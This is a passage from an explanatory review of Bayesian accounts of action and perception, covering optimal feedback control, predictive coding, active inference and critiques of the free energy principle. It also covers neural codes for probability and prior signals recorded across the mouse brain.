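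People move their aim in this way. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults aimed further from the penalty circle when the penalty was larger and when the circles were closer together. Across people and conditions, their aim points rose by 0.97 mm for each millimetre of increase in the best aim point, calculated from each person's own scatter. The best aim points accounted for only about half of the variation in actual aim points, so individuals were less accurate than the average suggests. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people's motor uncertainty changed during the task. Their aim points shifted away from the penalty, roughly along the line between the two circles, in qualitative agreement with the plan that would earn the most.

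It is less clear that people know how much their own movements vary. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* warns that pointing experiments of this kind are not very sensitive tests of such knowledge. One reason is that misjudging this variability can have little effect on the score. In the strip, a person whose scatter is 4 mm but who plans as if it were 5 mm aims 0.8 mm too far to the right and loses only about 0.4 points out of 97.

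People have planned less well in some other tasks. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people made quick out-and-back pen movements towards a line 30 cm away to earn points. Their plans remained worse than the best available even when they could see how variable their movements were. Körding and Wolpert also note in their review that people stop performing optimally as tasks become more complex.

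### Correcting only what matters

A fast touch depends mostly on where the person aims, but a longer movement leaves time to see and feel errors and correct them. People who repeat a movement rarely follow the same path twice, even when they succeed every time. The variation also has a pattern. When someone holds a pistol steady on a target, for example, their joints vary much more in combinations that leave the aim unchanged than in combinations that spoil it. Many older models don't explain this difference, because in them the brain plans a path for the hand and then corrects any departure from it.

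Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan explained the pattern with a theory called optimal feedback control. *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) sets out its mathematics. The theory replaces a planned path with a control law, a rule that turns the estimated state of the body into the next command to the muscles. The best control law corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort without helping the task, and it adds noise because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command.

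Todorov and Jordan call a deviation harmless if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. The cost-to-go is the total cost a person can expect between now and the end of the movement if every later command is the best one. They proved that, for a broad class of systems, the best command depends on the slope of the cost-to-go. It pushes the body towards states with a lower expected cost, and more gently when strong commands are tiring or noisy. If a deviation leads to a state where the slope is zero, there is no correction. The argument linking corrections to costs is exact only for small deviations, so they also solved 100 randomly generated control problems. On average, corrections were stronger for deviations that would have raised the cost more.

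Suppose a person has to bring their hands together, and it doesn't matter where. If both hands drift 1 cm to the right, they will still meet, so the best control law makes no correction. If they are about to stop 1 cm apart, one hand could close the gap alone, or each could move half a centimetre. When effort grows with the square of the command, sharing the correction takes half as much effort (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1). The hands will therefore seem to move as a unit, although no separate rule links them.

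Todorov and Jordan simulated this task with two moving points that started 20 cm apart. The signals about the points' state were noisy and arrived 50 milliseconds late. The points always stopped close together, but where they met varied widely. When the task was instead to put the midpoint between them at a fixed position, the points could end up apart, as long as they were on opposite sides of that position and about equally far from it. In a third simulation, a point had to pass through two small targets on its way to a final one. Its path varied least at the targets, and making one of them smaller reduced the variation there. Todorov and Jordan report that an experiment with people closely matched this last prediction.

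The controller cannot observe the state of the body directly. In these simulations it relied on a running estimate from a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state and corrects that prediction with each new signal, weighting each by its reliability. This is the same precision weighting as in the earlier examples, repeated from moment to moment. The control law uses this Bayesian estimate to choose movements, and the law itself depends on the cost function.

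The simulations are much simpler than a body. They replace the hands with points that move along a line, and what the controller minimizes is an assumption. People's movements vary in patterns similar to those an ideal controller produces in the simulations, but the simulations don't show how a brain finds a good control law for each new task.

### Belief and desire in a reach

In these experiments the posterior corresponds to belief and the cost function to desire, and an experimenter can change each separately. Blurring the cursor gives a person less information about where it is, but doesn't change how much they want to hit the target. Raising the penalty makes some misses worse without making them more likely at a given aim point. Körding and Wolpert define rational choice as maximising expected utility. Someone who adopts Dennett's intentional stance makes a similar assumption when they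 ask what a person would sensibly do.

Laboratory tasks can use points to represent what a person wants, but in everyday movement researchers have to infer the cost function from what people do. They have proposed, for example, that people make their reaches as smooth as possible, or as precise as possible at the end. Körding and Wolpert describe a more direct approach, in which volunteers repeatedly chose between pushing hard for a short time and pushing gently for longer. The cost function that best explained their choices was fairly complicated and matched none of the existing proposals. Researchers cannot learn everything about the cost function from choices, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. A wrong prior can also compensate for a wrong cost function when a modeller fits both to the same behaviour. The theory of active inference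 does not use a separate cost function.

Unlike an ordinary belief, the posterior can guide people's movements without their being able to report it. All ten participants in the hidden-shift experiment said afterwards that they had not noticed the shift. Without feedback, their hands went about 1 cm to the left of the target, yet if asked where the cursor was, they would presumably have said it was at their fingertip.

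## Action as the fulfilment of predictions

Active inference replaces the cost function with a prediction. According to this theory, a person picks up a glass because their brain predicts how their hand and arm will feel when holding it, and their muscles then make the prediction come true. The theory extends an account of perception called predictive coding.

### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, each level of the brain's sensory hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level compares the prediction with the signal it receives and sends back only the difference, the prediction error. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, give reading as an example. The meaning of a phrase predicts certain words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges. If the edges don't match the predicted letter, the error travels upwards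 until some level changes its estimate.

Engineers have long compressed video by transmitting only what differs from the previous frame. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces the use of this method in neuroscience from a 1982 model of the retina to David Mumford's 1992 theory of the whole cortex. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a working network in 1999, and Friston later showed that its rules approximate Bayesian inference.

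Suppose that one level has to estimate an object's height. The level above predicts 10 cm with a variance of 1, and the senses report 13 cm with a variance of 4. The estimate starts at 10, and both errors then pull on it, each weighted by its precision:

change in estimate = 0.4 × [(13 − estimate)/4 − (estimate − 10)/1]

The 0.4 is a step size, which sets how quickly the estimate moves.

| Estimate | Pull towards the signal | Pull towards the prediction | Change |
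|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 10.3 | 0.675 | 0.3 | +0.15 |
| 10.45 | 0.638 | 0.45 | +0.075 |
| 10.525 | 0.619 | 0.525 | +0.038 |
| 10.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each step halves the distance to 10.6, where the estimate settles. This is the same Bayesian answer that precision weighting gave for sight and touch with these numbers. The errors remain at the end, but they balance. In a hierarchy with more levels, the error relative to the predicted 10 would pass to the level above, which might revise its prediction.

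This procedure is more useful when the exact calculation is hard. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, describes an animal that judges the size of food from the light it reflects, which increases with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 but receives a light intensity of 2, which alone suggests a size of about 1.4. The prior and the sensory noise both have a variance of 1. The posterior is no longer a bell curve, and computing it exactly requires integrating over every possible size. A few simple units can still find the posterior's peak, about 1.6, by exchanging only errors and estimates.

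The same errors can drive learning. If food keeps turning out smaller than expected, small changes in connection strengths gradually lower the expected size, and other changes adjust the variances. In this simple network, each change depends only on the connection's current strength and the activity at its two ends. However, the network estimates only the most likely size, not how uncertain that estimate is.

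### Free energy

A more general method works with a whole distribution. Let s be the hidden state of the world, o the observation, and p(o, s) the generative model. Let q(s) be the system's current guess, a probability for each possible state. The variational free energy of the guess is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E_q means the average over states, weighted by q. Since p(o, s) equals p(s|o) × p(o), this is the same as

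F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The second term, −ln p(o), is called surprisal, and it is large when the model gives the observation a low probability.

Once an observation has arrived, its surprisal is fixed, so changing the guess can lower F only by bringing the guess closer to the posterior. Because the gap between the guess and the posterior is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal.

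In the example of the animal waiting for a stimulus on its left or right, the animal's model assigned the faint evidence a joint probability of 0.32 with the right and 0.12 with the left. These sum to 0.44, so the surprisal is −ln 0.44 = 0.821.

| Guessed probability of the right | Gap from the posterior | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.821 | 0.937 |
| 0.8 (the prior) | 0.014 | 0.821 | 0.835 |
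| 0.727 (the posterior) | 0 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

The animal could calculate F for any guess from 0.32 and 0.12 without adding them up. That saves little effort with two states, but the animal may still be able to search for the guess with the lowest F when there are too many causes to sum over.

In the height example, if the guess is a single value, F comes down to the same sum that the best estimate from sight and touch made smallest,

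(estimate − 10)²/2 + (13 − estimate)²/8

plus terms that don't depend on the estimate. The steps in the first table go downhill on this curve, so predictive coding is one way to lower free energy. If the guess is a bell curve with an adjustable width, F is lowest at a mean of 10.6 and a variance of 0.8, which is the full posterior.

### Moving until the signal matches

Revising the guess does not change the surprisal, but acting can, because it can change the observation. Suppose the 10 and 13 are now the predicted and sensed positions of a hand. Revising the estimate from 10 to 10.6 lowers the sum of squares above from 1.125 to 0.9. If the system instead keeps its estimate at 10 and moves the hand until the sensed position is also 10, the sum falls to zero.

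In the theory, both processes run at the same time. If the signal changes by the same rule and with the same step size as the estimate, the estimate first rises to nearly 10.5, and then the estimate and the signal both fall to 10. This works only because the prediction of 10 stays fixed. If the prediction changed to match the evidence, the person would conclude that the hand was at 13 and leave it there. Whether the prediction or the signal changes depends partly on their relative precision.

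Adams and colleagues suggested that voluntary movement uses the same reflexes as the knee jerk. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the thigh muscle stretches, sensors in the muscle detect the stretch, and neurons in the spinal cord make the muscle contract. In voluntary movement, they proposed, the motor cortex sends down a prediction of the sensors' signals. The spinal cord compares this prediction with the actual signals, and the error makes the muscle contract until the two agree. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the prediction as a set point for the reflex, much like the temperature set on a thermostat.

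In more conventional theories, the brain works out which commands will produce the desired result and uses a copy of those commands to predict how the movement will feel. Adams and colleagues proposed that the brain needs only the prediction, which reflexes turn into muscle activity. They argued that the anatomy is consistent with this, because pathways descending from the motor cortex resemble those that supposedly carry predictions down through the visual system. Neural evidence must settle whether those visual pathways do carry predictions.

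Replacing commands with predictions may move the difficulty elsewhere. A person can reach the same cup with many combinations of joint angles, and the brain has to settle on one of them to predict what every muscle sensor will report. *Embodied skillful performance* therefore objects that the proposal only appears to solve the hardest part of the problem. Reflexes turn the predicted sensations into muscle activity, but the brain still has to get from the cup's position to a prediction about the arm. In optimal feedback control, the cost function helped to settle that kind of choice.

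In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) argued that a theory of action does not need reward or utility. They used a standard problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. Their simulated agent solved it by acting to lower free energy, with no reward for reaching the goal. The goal was still built into the agent's expectations. It expected to move in ways that would take it there, and these expectations guided its actions in place of a reward.

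### Choosing between plans

Reflexes can fulfil a prediction about the next moment, but a person also has to choose between plans whose results lie further ahead. F scores a guess about an observation that has already arrived. To score a plan, active inference uses a different quantity, the expected free energy, G:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outcomes the plan is predicted to produce from the outcomes the system prefers. Preferences are expressed as probabilities, so a system that prefers red to blue gives red the higher probability. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the system knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−G), and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) gives the same rule.

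Suppose that the preferred outcomes are red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, and that there is no ambiguity. One plan gives red with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2:

G of the first plan = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

G of the second plan = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

The values of exp(−G) are about 0.96 and 0.26, so the system chooses the first plan about 79% of the time.

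This differs from maximising expected utility. A plan that made red certain would score 0.11, worse than the 0.04 for a plan that gives red only 80% of the time. Risk is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the preferred distribution, so the best plan here gives red exactly 90% of the time. Someone who simply valued red more than blue would want red every time. A modeller can get closer to this by making the preference more extreme. If the preferred probability of red is 0.99, certain red scores 0.01 and the 80% plan scores 0.43.

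Ambiguity gives the system a reason to seek information. Suppose two plans both end with drawing a ball from a box. Under the first plan, the box is certain to contain 80% red balls and 20% blue. Under the second, the box has a 0.8 probability of containing only red balls and a 0.2 probability of containing only blue. Both plans give red with probability 0.8, so their risk is the same. But under the first plan, the colour would be uncertain even if the box's contents were known, and this adds about 0.50 to that plan's G. The system therefore chooses the second plan, in which the ball's colour reveals what the box contains, about 62% of the time. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) describes the same trade-off as maximising expected information gain while minimising expected cost.

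Several formulas are called expected free energy, and they agree only under certain assumptions. One version in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) measures risk over hidden states instead of outcomes. Deriving another version from it requires assuming that the system's forecast and its preferences relate hidden states to observations in the same way.

### From brains to anything that lasts

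Friston's free energy principle is more general than any of this. It is the claim that an observer can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as performing inference about them. One informal argument for it concerns survival. A fish stays in water and a human body stays near 37°C, so other conditions are improbable for such a creature and have high surprisal. An animal that survives must keep its surprisal low on average. As Adams and colleagues explain, it can't calculate surprisal directly, but it can lower free energy, which is never less than the surprisal. (Critics ask why such an animal would not simply settle in a dark, quiet room. The answer depends on what it prefers.)

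The formal argument starts from physics. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) consider a system that changes partly in regular ways and partly at random. The system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in each condition no longer changes. They then look for a boundary that separates the states of a thing from everything else.

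In the usual version, this boundary consists of sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. For a cell, the sensory states might be the surface of the membrane, and the active states might be the filaments beneath it. The boundary is a Markov blanket if, given its state, the state of the inside gives no further information about the outside.

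*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) sets out the next two steps of the argument. First, the system's regular motion has a part that moves it towards more probable states, which lowers surprisal, and a part that circulates among equally probable ones, called solenoidal flow. Water that swirls around a basin as it drains moves in both ways. Second, each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability distribution over external states, so an observer can treat the average internal state as standing for the distribution. When the blanket changes, the average internal state moves as though the system were updating beliefs about the outside. The comparison between the principle and the intentional stance depends heavily on what "as though" means here.

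Friston and colleagues accept that the free energy principle is not falsifiable as mathematics, so no experiment on the brain could refute it. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics. No one can learn to throw a ball from that principle, but it can be used to simulate a particular throw. Similarly, adding a specific generative model for a specific animal to the free energy principle produces a falsifiable theory. By the same reasoning, finding no prediction errors in the cortex would count against predictive coding but not against the free energy principle, and good evidence for predictive coding would not show that the principle holds for everything that lasts.

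### Disputes over the derivation

The free energy principle can still fail as mathematics if its conclusions do not follow from its assumptions. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several such gaps in Friston's original 2013 argument. Their critique does not apply to models that simply assume an agent lowers free energy, which include most active inference models of behaviour.

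One gap is that Friston's papers had defined the blanket in two ways that are not equivalent. The first requires that the inside and outside do not influence each other directly, and the second that they are statistically independent once the state of the boundary is known. Biehl and colleagues constructed small linear systems that met either condition without the other. The first can hold without the second when, for example, outdoor temperature affects a room only through the walls. The walls' current temperature does not depend only on the morning's weather, so the room's temperature may still reflect that weather and provide information about the temperature outside now that the walls' temperature does not.

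Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples to the central step, in which the internal states lower a free energy. Even where that step held, the encoded distribution could be arbitrarily far from the posterior. The original argument relied on inferring a zero gap between the two distributions from a zero slope, but the slope can be zero when the gap is large.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They wrote that the principle applies only when both conditions on the blanket hold, which early papers had not made explicit. Certain solenoidal flows across the boundary must also be absent. The size of the gap doesn't matter as long as it is roughly the same everywhere, because the direction of descent is then unchanged. They conceded that nothing guarantees this uniformity. They also stressed that the inferential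 description applies to average internal states, and compared this to averaging a brain's responses over many trials.

This reply narrows the original claim considerably. Biehl and colleagues regard the later version as a different proposal that their counterexamples do not refute. They add that if the state of the boundary determines the average internal state, it is unclear why we should say that the inside rather than the boundary encodes beliefs about the outside.

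In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and weakly coupled. They held only in a very narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. Sunlight, for example, affects an eye far more than the eye affects the sun.

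They also objected to reasoning from averages. The average change across all the occasions when the boundary is in a given state may not match the change on any one of them. If half the cars at a junction are heading north and half south at the same speed, their average velocity is zero, though every car is moving. Predicting where a particular car will go requires its history, which the average leaves out. Aguilera and colleagues made a similar point about evolution. Even if a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

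Supporters accepted much of this criticism. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) agreed that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and derived the exact conditions under which it produces one when the steady state is a bell curve. They argued that large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours will probably meet these conditions, but left open whether real systems are like that. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that the usual version of the principle is unsuitable for some simple systems and conjectured that a version describing whole histories instead of momentary states would do better. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledged an ambiguity in earlier papers but argued that the critics had misunderstood how surprisal relates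 to free energy.

### A test on chemical spots

Most of this debate concerned equations for small or idealised systems. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) studied a richer case, a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die, so they seem like good candidates for having Markov blankets. Pearson measured the concentration inside each spot and in a ring around it, and asked whether the two became independent once the flow of chemicals across the boundary was known.

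They did not. In about 96,000 observations of spots, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships rose from 0.075 to 0.130 when Pearson took the flow into account. This is probably because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Someone who knows the difference between two numbers can work out one from the other, even if the numbers are otherwise unrelated. Using the concentration at the boundary instead lowered the dependence by only about a fifth.

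A thick band of the surrounding chemicals, about as wide as a spot's radius, did work as a blanket, leaving almost no dependence between the inside and the outside. But Pearson then drew circles of the same size where there were no spots, and an even thinner band was enough. This supports proponents' expectation that local interactions produce blankets, but it also means that a blanket does not distinguish a spot from an empty patch of the same fluid. The test was limited because it used averages of the inside and outside at single moments, and because the simulation had no randomness, whereas Friston assumes some.

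Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose as a spot approached division and fell when the spot divided, closely following a much simpler measure of how far the spot's shape was from average. The equations that drive the chemicals contain no beliefs or predictions, and the free energy would have been the same whether or not the spots were inferring anything.

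## How neurons might carry probabilities

A researcher can calculate a probability from the activity of almost any neuron, whether or not the rest of the brain uses that probability, just as one can calculate a free energy for Pearson's chemical spots. In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) therefore propose that neural activity represents a probability distribution if patterns of activity can be mapped to distributions and later processing in the brain uses those patterns according to the rules of probability under that mapping.

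### Why decoding is not enough

It is easy to find a mapping from neural activity to probabilities. Suppose a neuron fires faster when an approaching car is moving faster. A researcher who knows how noisy the neuron is, and how fast cars usually go, can use Bayes' rule to turn any firing rate into a probability for each possible speed. But the researcher did this calculation, and the rest of the brain may treat the firing rate as a single estimate of speed. If this kind of decoding were enough to show that a neuron represents a probability distribution, every neuron that carries information would represent one. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) call this problem "pan-probabilism" in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*.

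Researchers can also easily mistake something that accompanies uncertainty for uncertainty itself. If an experimenter makes an animal less sure of a line's tilt by lowering the contrast, and a cell then fires less, the cell may only be responding to contrast. Lippl and colleagues therefore require source invariance, which means that the activity should reflect uncertainty whatever its cause. The experimenter could check this by making the line hard to judge in another way, such as showing it very briefly at full contrast.

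A cell might pass this test and still only provide input to a rule of thumb, such as "wait longer when unsure". Lippl and colleagues also require what they call probabilistic transfer, meaning that the representation should make new tasks easier to learn. A person who represents how probable each speed is can use the same probabilities to decide whether to cross the road and whether to roll a ball across it. The two decisions differ only in how bad each outcome would be, but a rule of thumb for crossing would be little help with the ball.

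Neither requirement depends on the brain's prior being accurate. Lippl and colleagues point out that statisticians often use a wrong generative model, and nobody concludes that their calculations are not probabilistic.

### Adding spikes to multiply probabilities

Researchers have proposed three main ways for neurons to represent probability distributions, and each makes some calculations easier than others. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains one of them, probabilistic population codes, which Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget set out in 2006. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same thing, so a given response could have come from several stimuli, some more probably than others. In this theory, the response therefore specifies a likelihood for each stimulus.

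A simple case has two cells. The "right" cell fires four spikes on average when a stimulus is on the right and two when it is on the left, and the "left" cell does the opposite. If the counts vary around these averages in the usual random way (a Poisson distribution), then

P(spikes|right) / P(spikes|left) = 2^(spikes from the right cell − spikes from the left cell)

Every extra spike from the right cell doubles the odds that the stimulus is on the right. Suppose a flash makes the right cell fire 5 spikes and the left cell 3, so the odds are 4 to 1. A sound makes a similar pair of cells fire 4 and 3 spikes, so the odds are 2 to 1. If a third pair adds up these spikes, its totals are 9 and 6, and the odds are 8 to 1. This is the product of 4 and 2, as Bayes' rule requires for independent signals. A prior can enter in the same way. For example, a prior probability of 0.8 for the right means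 odds of 4 to 1, which has the same effect as two more spikes from the right cell.

The cells that add up the spikes need no information about how bright the flash was. If a brighter flash doubles all the average counts, each spike from the right cell still doubles the odds. The evidence is usually stronger only because there are more spikes.

For a continuous quantity such as height, the activity could stand for two numbers, the precision and the precision times the mean. In the earlier example, sight gave 10 cm with a precision of 1 and touch gave 13 cm with a precision of 0.25. The pairs are (1, 10) and (0.25, 3.25), and adding them gives (1.25, 13.25). Dividing 13.25 by 1.25 gives 10.6 cm, the correct combined estimate.

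Adding probabilities is harder in this code than multiplying them. To find the probability that a stimulus is on the right regardless of its colour, a brain has to add the probabilities for each colour, an operation called marginalisation. To do this in a population code, neurons would have to multiply and divide one another's activity. Haefner and colleagues consider such operations biologically plausible.

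The theory also makes assumptions about neurons that are only roughly true. One is that the variance of a cell's spike count rises in proportion to its mean when contrast or attention changes. Echeveste and Lengyel cite evidence that the ratio of variance to mean can change when a stimulus appears or its contrast changes. They consider another assumption more important, that a weighted sum of the activity is enough to recover the likelihood even when contrast varies. Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys have confirmed this, but the experiments varied at most one extra feature such as contrast. Theoretical work suggests that the assumption could easily fail in natural scenes, where many such features vary at once.

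### Sampling and expected values

In a sampling code, the activity at each moment stands for one possible state of the world, and the brain spends more time on the more probable states. For a height with a posterior mean of 10.6 cm and a variance of 0.8, the activity might stand for 10.1 cm, then 11.6, then 10.3. A wider posterior would produce more variable activity. The main prediction of *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) is that variability in the cortex directly encodes perceptual uncertainty in this way. This would help explain why cortical activity becomes less variable when a stimulus appears.

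A network can produce such samples by repeatedly moving towards more probable states while random noise disturbs it. The samples make many calculations simple. The probability that the object is shorter than 11 cm is the share of samples below 11. Marginalisation needs no extra computation, because a circuit that needs only the height can ignore the neurons that represent colour. But sampling takes time. Halving the error in an average takes four times as many samples even if they are independent, and successive samples in a real network tend to resemble each other.

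The third proposal, distributed distributional codes, extends the familiar idea that each cell has a preferred stimulus. When the brain is certain, a cell fires as it normally would for that state of the world. When the brain is uncertain, the cell fires at an average of its responses to the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

firing rate = Σ P(state|signals) × response to that state

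Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for a stimulus on the right and 5 times for one on the left. If the posterior probability that the stimulus is on the right is 0.73, the cell fires about 16 times a second.

This code is well suited to choosing actions. If the loss from an action depends on the state in a way that matches some weighted sum of the cells' responses, the same weighted sum of their firing rates gives the expected loss, without reconstructing the distribution first. Marginalisation is also easy, but combining two independent signals requires multiplying firing rates and then rescaling the result. A limited set of firing rates may also be compatible with many different distributions.

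### Why the same data fit several codes

Testing one of these codes also requires an assumption about what the neurons represent. Each cell in the primary visual cortex responds most strongly to lines at a particular tilt. Higher contrast strengthens a cell's responses to all tilts by about the same proportion, so it hardly affects how selective the cell is. This looks like evidence against sampling if the cells represent tilt, because higher contrast should then make the samples cluster around the true value and make each cell more selective.

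But the cells may represent something other than tilt, such as how strongly a small striped patch is present in one part of the image. Haefner and colleagues describe sampling models of this kind whose cells respond to contrast roughly as real ones do. One of these models even looks like a probabilistic population code if one assumes that its cells represent tilt.

The codes are also related mathematically. Averaging samples over time can give the expected values that a distributed distributional code carries, and for many distributions these values can be converted exactly to and from the numbers in a population code. A Kalman filter, the running estimator in Todorov and Jordan's simulations, must multiply probabilities when a signal arrives and marginalise when it predicts the next state. Haefner and colleagues suggest a brain might use different codes for the two steps.

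They conclude that all three proposals can explain most existing observations, at least roughly. The possible exception is the activity of the visual cortex in the dark. If an observer's generative model is accurate, its posteriors must average out to its prior. In the example of the animal waiting for a stimulus, the posterior for the right is 0.73 on the 44% of occasions when faint evidence arrives and 0.86 on the other 56%, which averages to the prior of 0.8. In complete darkness there is no visual evidence, so the posterior should equal the prior. If neural activity consists of samples from the posterior, activity in the dark should have the same distribution as activity during a representative selection of natural scenes.

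Pietro Berkes and colleagues tested this in ferrets in 2011. They could not statistically distinguish the two distributions in mature animals, and the distributions became more alike as the ferrets developed. Haefner and colleagues think this result is much harder to explain with the other two codes. But the argument depends on the assumption that a ferret's brain treats darkness as a lack of information, not as evidence about the world, such as evidence that it is night.

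Switching off part of the brain might better distinguish sampling from a population code. According to Haefner and colleagues, activity in connected areas would become less variable if the brain uses sampling, but weaker on average if it uses a population code.

### A prior across the mouse brain

Knill and Pouget had almost no neural data to test their coding hypothesis with when they proposed it in 2004. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, has since recorded from most of the mouse brain during a single task. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used these recordings to look for a prior.

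The 139 mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and earned water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. The probability that the pattern would be on the right switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 20 to 100 trials, with no signal that it had changed. On some trials the contrast was zero, so the mice couldn't see the pattern and had to guess from experience.

The mice guessed correctly on 58.7% of these trials. A mouse that knew the current probability and always chose the likelier side would have been right 80% of the time, but the mice had to infer the probability from earlier trials. Findling and colleagues found that an observer that makes this inference optimally, then chooses each side with the probability it assigns to that side, would have scored 61.1%. The mice took about twice as long as this observer to adjust after a switch. Their expectations affected their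 choices most at zero contrast and hardly at all at full contrast, as Bayes' rule predicts. A habit of turning the wheel one way would have had the same effect at every contrast.

Findling and colleagues then tried to decode the optimal observer's prior from activity in the half-second or so before each pattern appeared. This can easily produce false positives, because both the prior and the recordings drift slowly and may drift together by chance. To guard against this, they simulated 1,000 alternative sequences of trials for each session and checked whether the neural activity matched the real sequence better than it matched at least 95% of the simulated ones.

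The prior was decodable in 73 of 242 brain regions, or 30.2%. About 12 regions would have passed this threshold by chance. A stricter analysis, which added images of activity across the upper surface of the cortex and corrected for the number of regions, left 58 regions, or 24.0%. These included the primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it visual signals, as well as areas involved in decisions and movement. Most regions had too few recordings for a sensitive test, so the true number may be higher.

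Some of these signals could have come from the mice's posture, since a mouse that expects the pattern on the right may lean that way. Findling and colleagues could decode the prior from the animal's body in 38% of the sessions with suitable video. But after they subtracted the part of the prior that the video predicted, they could still decode the rest from the neurons. In the two visual areas, they could also decode what remained after subtracting the part that eye position predicted.

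These results count against the idea that the brain adds its expectations only right before a decision. They also show that the different kinds of information needed for Bayesian inference are often in the same place. Of the 40 regions that carried information about the pattern itself, 25 also carried the prior.

The mice did not use quite the same prior that Findling and colleagues decoded. A running average of the mouse's own choices over about the last five or six trials explained its behaviour better than the optimal prior did. A mouse that turned the wheel the wrong way learned from the missing reward that the pattern had been on the other side, but it still became more likely to repeat its mistake. The decoded prior had the same flaw. Using this shortcut would put a mouse's performance only 1.9% below that of an optimal observer. The behaviour is therefore close to Bayesian, but the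 mice probably did not do the calculation that an ideal observer would.

It is also unclear how the brain uses the signal. The decoded prior predicted the mice's choices, most strongly when there was nothing to see, which fits the second half of Haefner and colleagues' test. But this is only a correlation, because Findling and colleagues did not alter the signal to see whether the choices changed. They also found that the prior decoded from one region often helped to predict the prior decoded from another a moment later, in loops between early and later stages of processing. They take this as support for inference that runs in many directions at once, but the pattern could also arise if a third region sent the same signal to both at slightly different times.

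The study also does not identify which code the neurons use. The logarithm of the odds could be decoded from a weighted sum of activity, as a population code requires, but so could the probability itself. For probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, a graph of one against the other is almost a straight line, so a method that can decode either will usually decode both. Findling and colleagues acknowledge that a prior over just two options is too simple to distinguish the codes well.

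The signal may not even be a pure probability, because the more probable side in this task also had the larger expected reward. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) separated the two by keeping the probabilities fixed and varying the rewards. Eight mice listened to a burst of tones and licked a spout on the left or right, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. For 90 to 130 trials at a time, correct answers on one side earned more sugar water. All three cortical areas analysed, including the auditory cortex, carried the resulting expectation of reward. So a signal can spread widely through the cortex and influence choices without representing what is probable. Experimenters can change belief and desire separately in a reaching task, but this does not mean that a mouse's brain represents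 them separately.

### Uncertainty in the visual cortex of monkeys

Walker and colleagues (2020) looked for the uncertainty of the evidence instead of a prior. Their monkeys saw a striped pattern and judged whether its tilt came from a narrow or a wide range around the same central angle. The best answer depends on both the monkey's estimate of the tilt and its uncertainty. Suppose the two ranges are used equally often, and their tilts follow bell curves with standard deviations of 3° and 15°. An observer whose measurements have a standard deviation of 2° should answer "narrow" whenever the tilt seems to be within 6.3° of the centre. If the standard deviation of the measurements rises to 8°, the limit should widen to 11.6°, because noise can often make a pattern from the narrow range seem farther from the centre than it is.

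Walker and colleagues used a neural network to decode a likelihood function from activity in the monkey's primary visual cortex on each trial. The function's width measured uncertainty about the image's tilt, and it fluctuated even when the image did not change. These fluctuations helped predict the monkeys' answers. Haefner and colleagues describe the result as decoded uncertainty predicting shifts in the animals' decision criteria.

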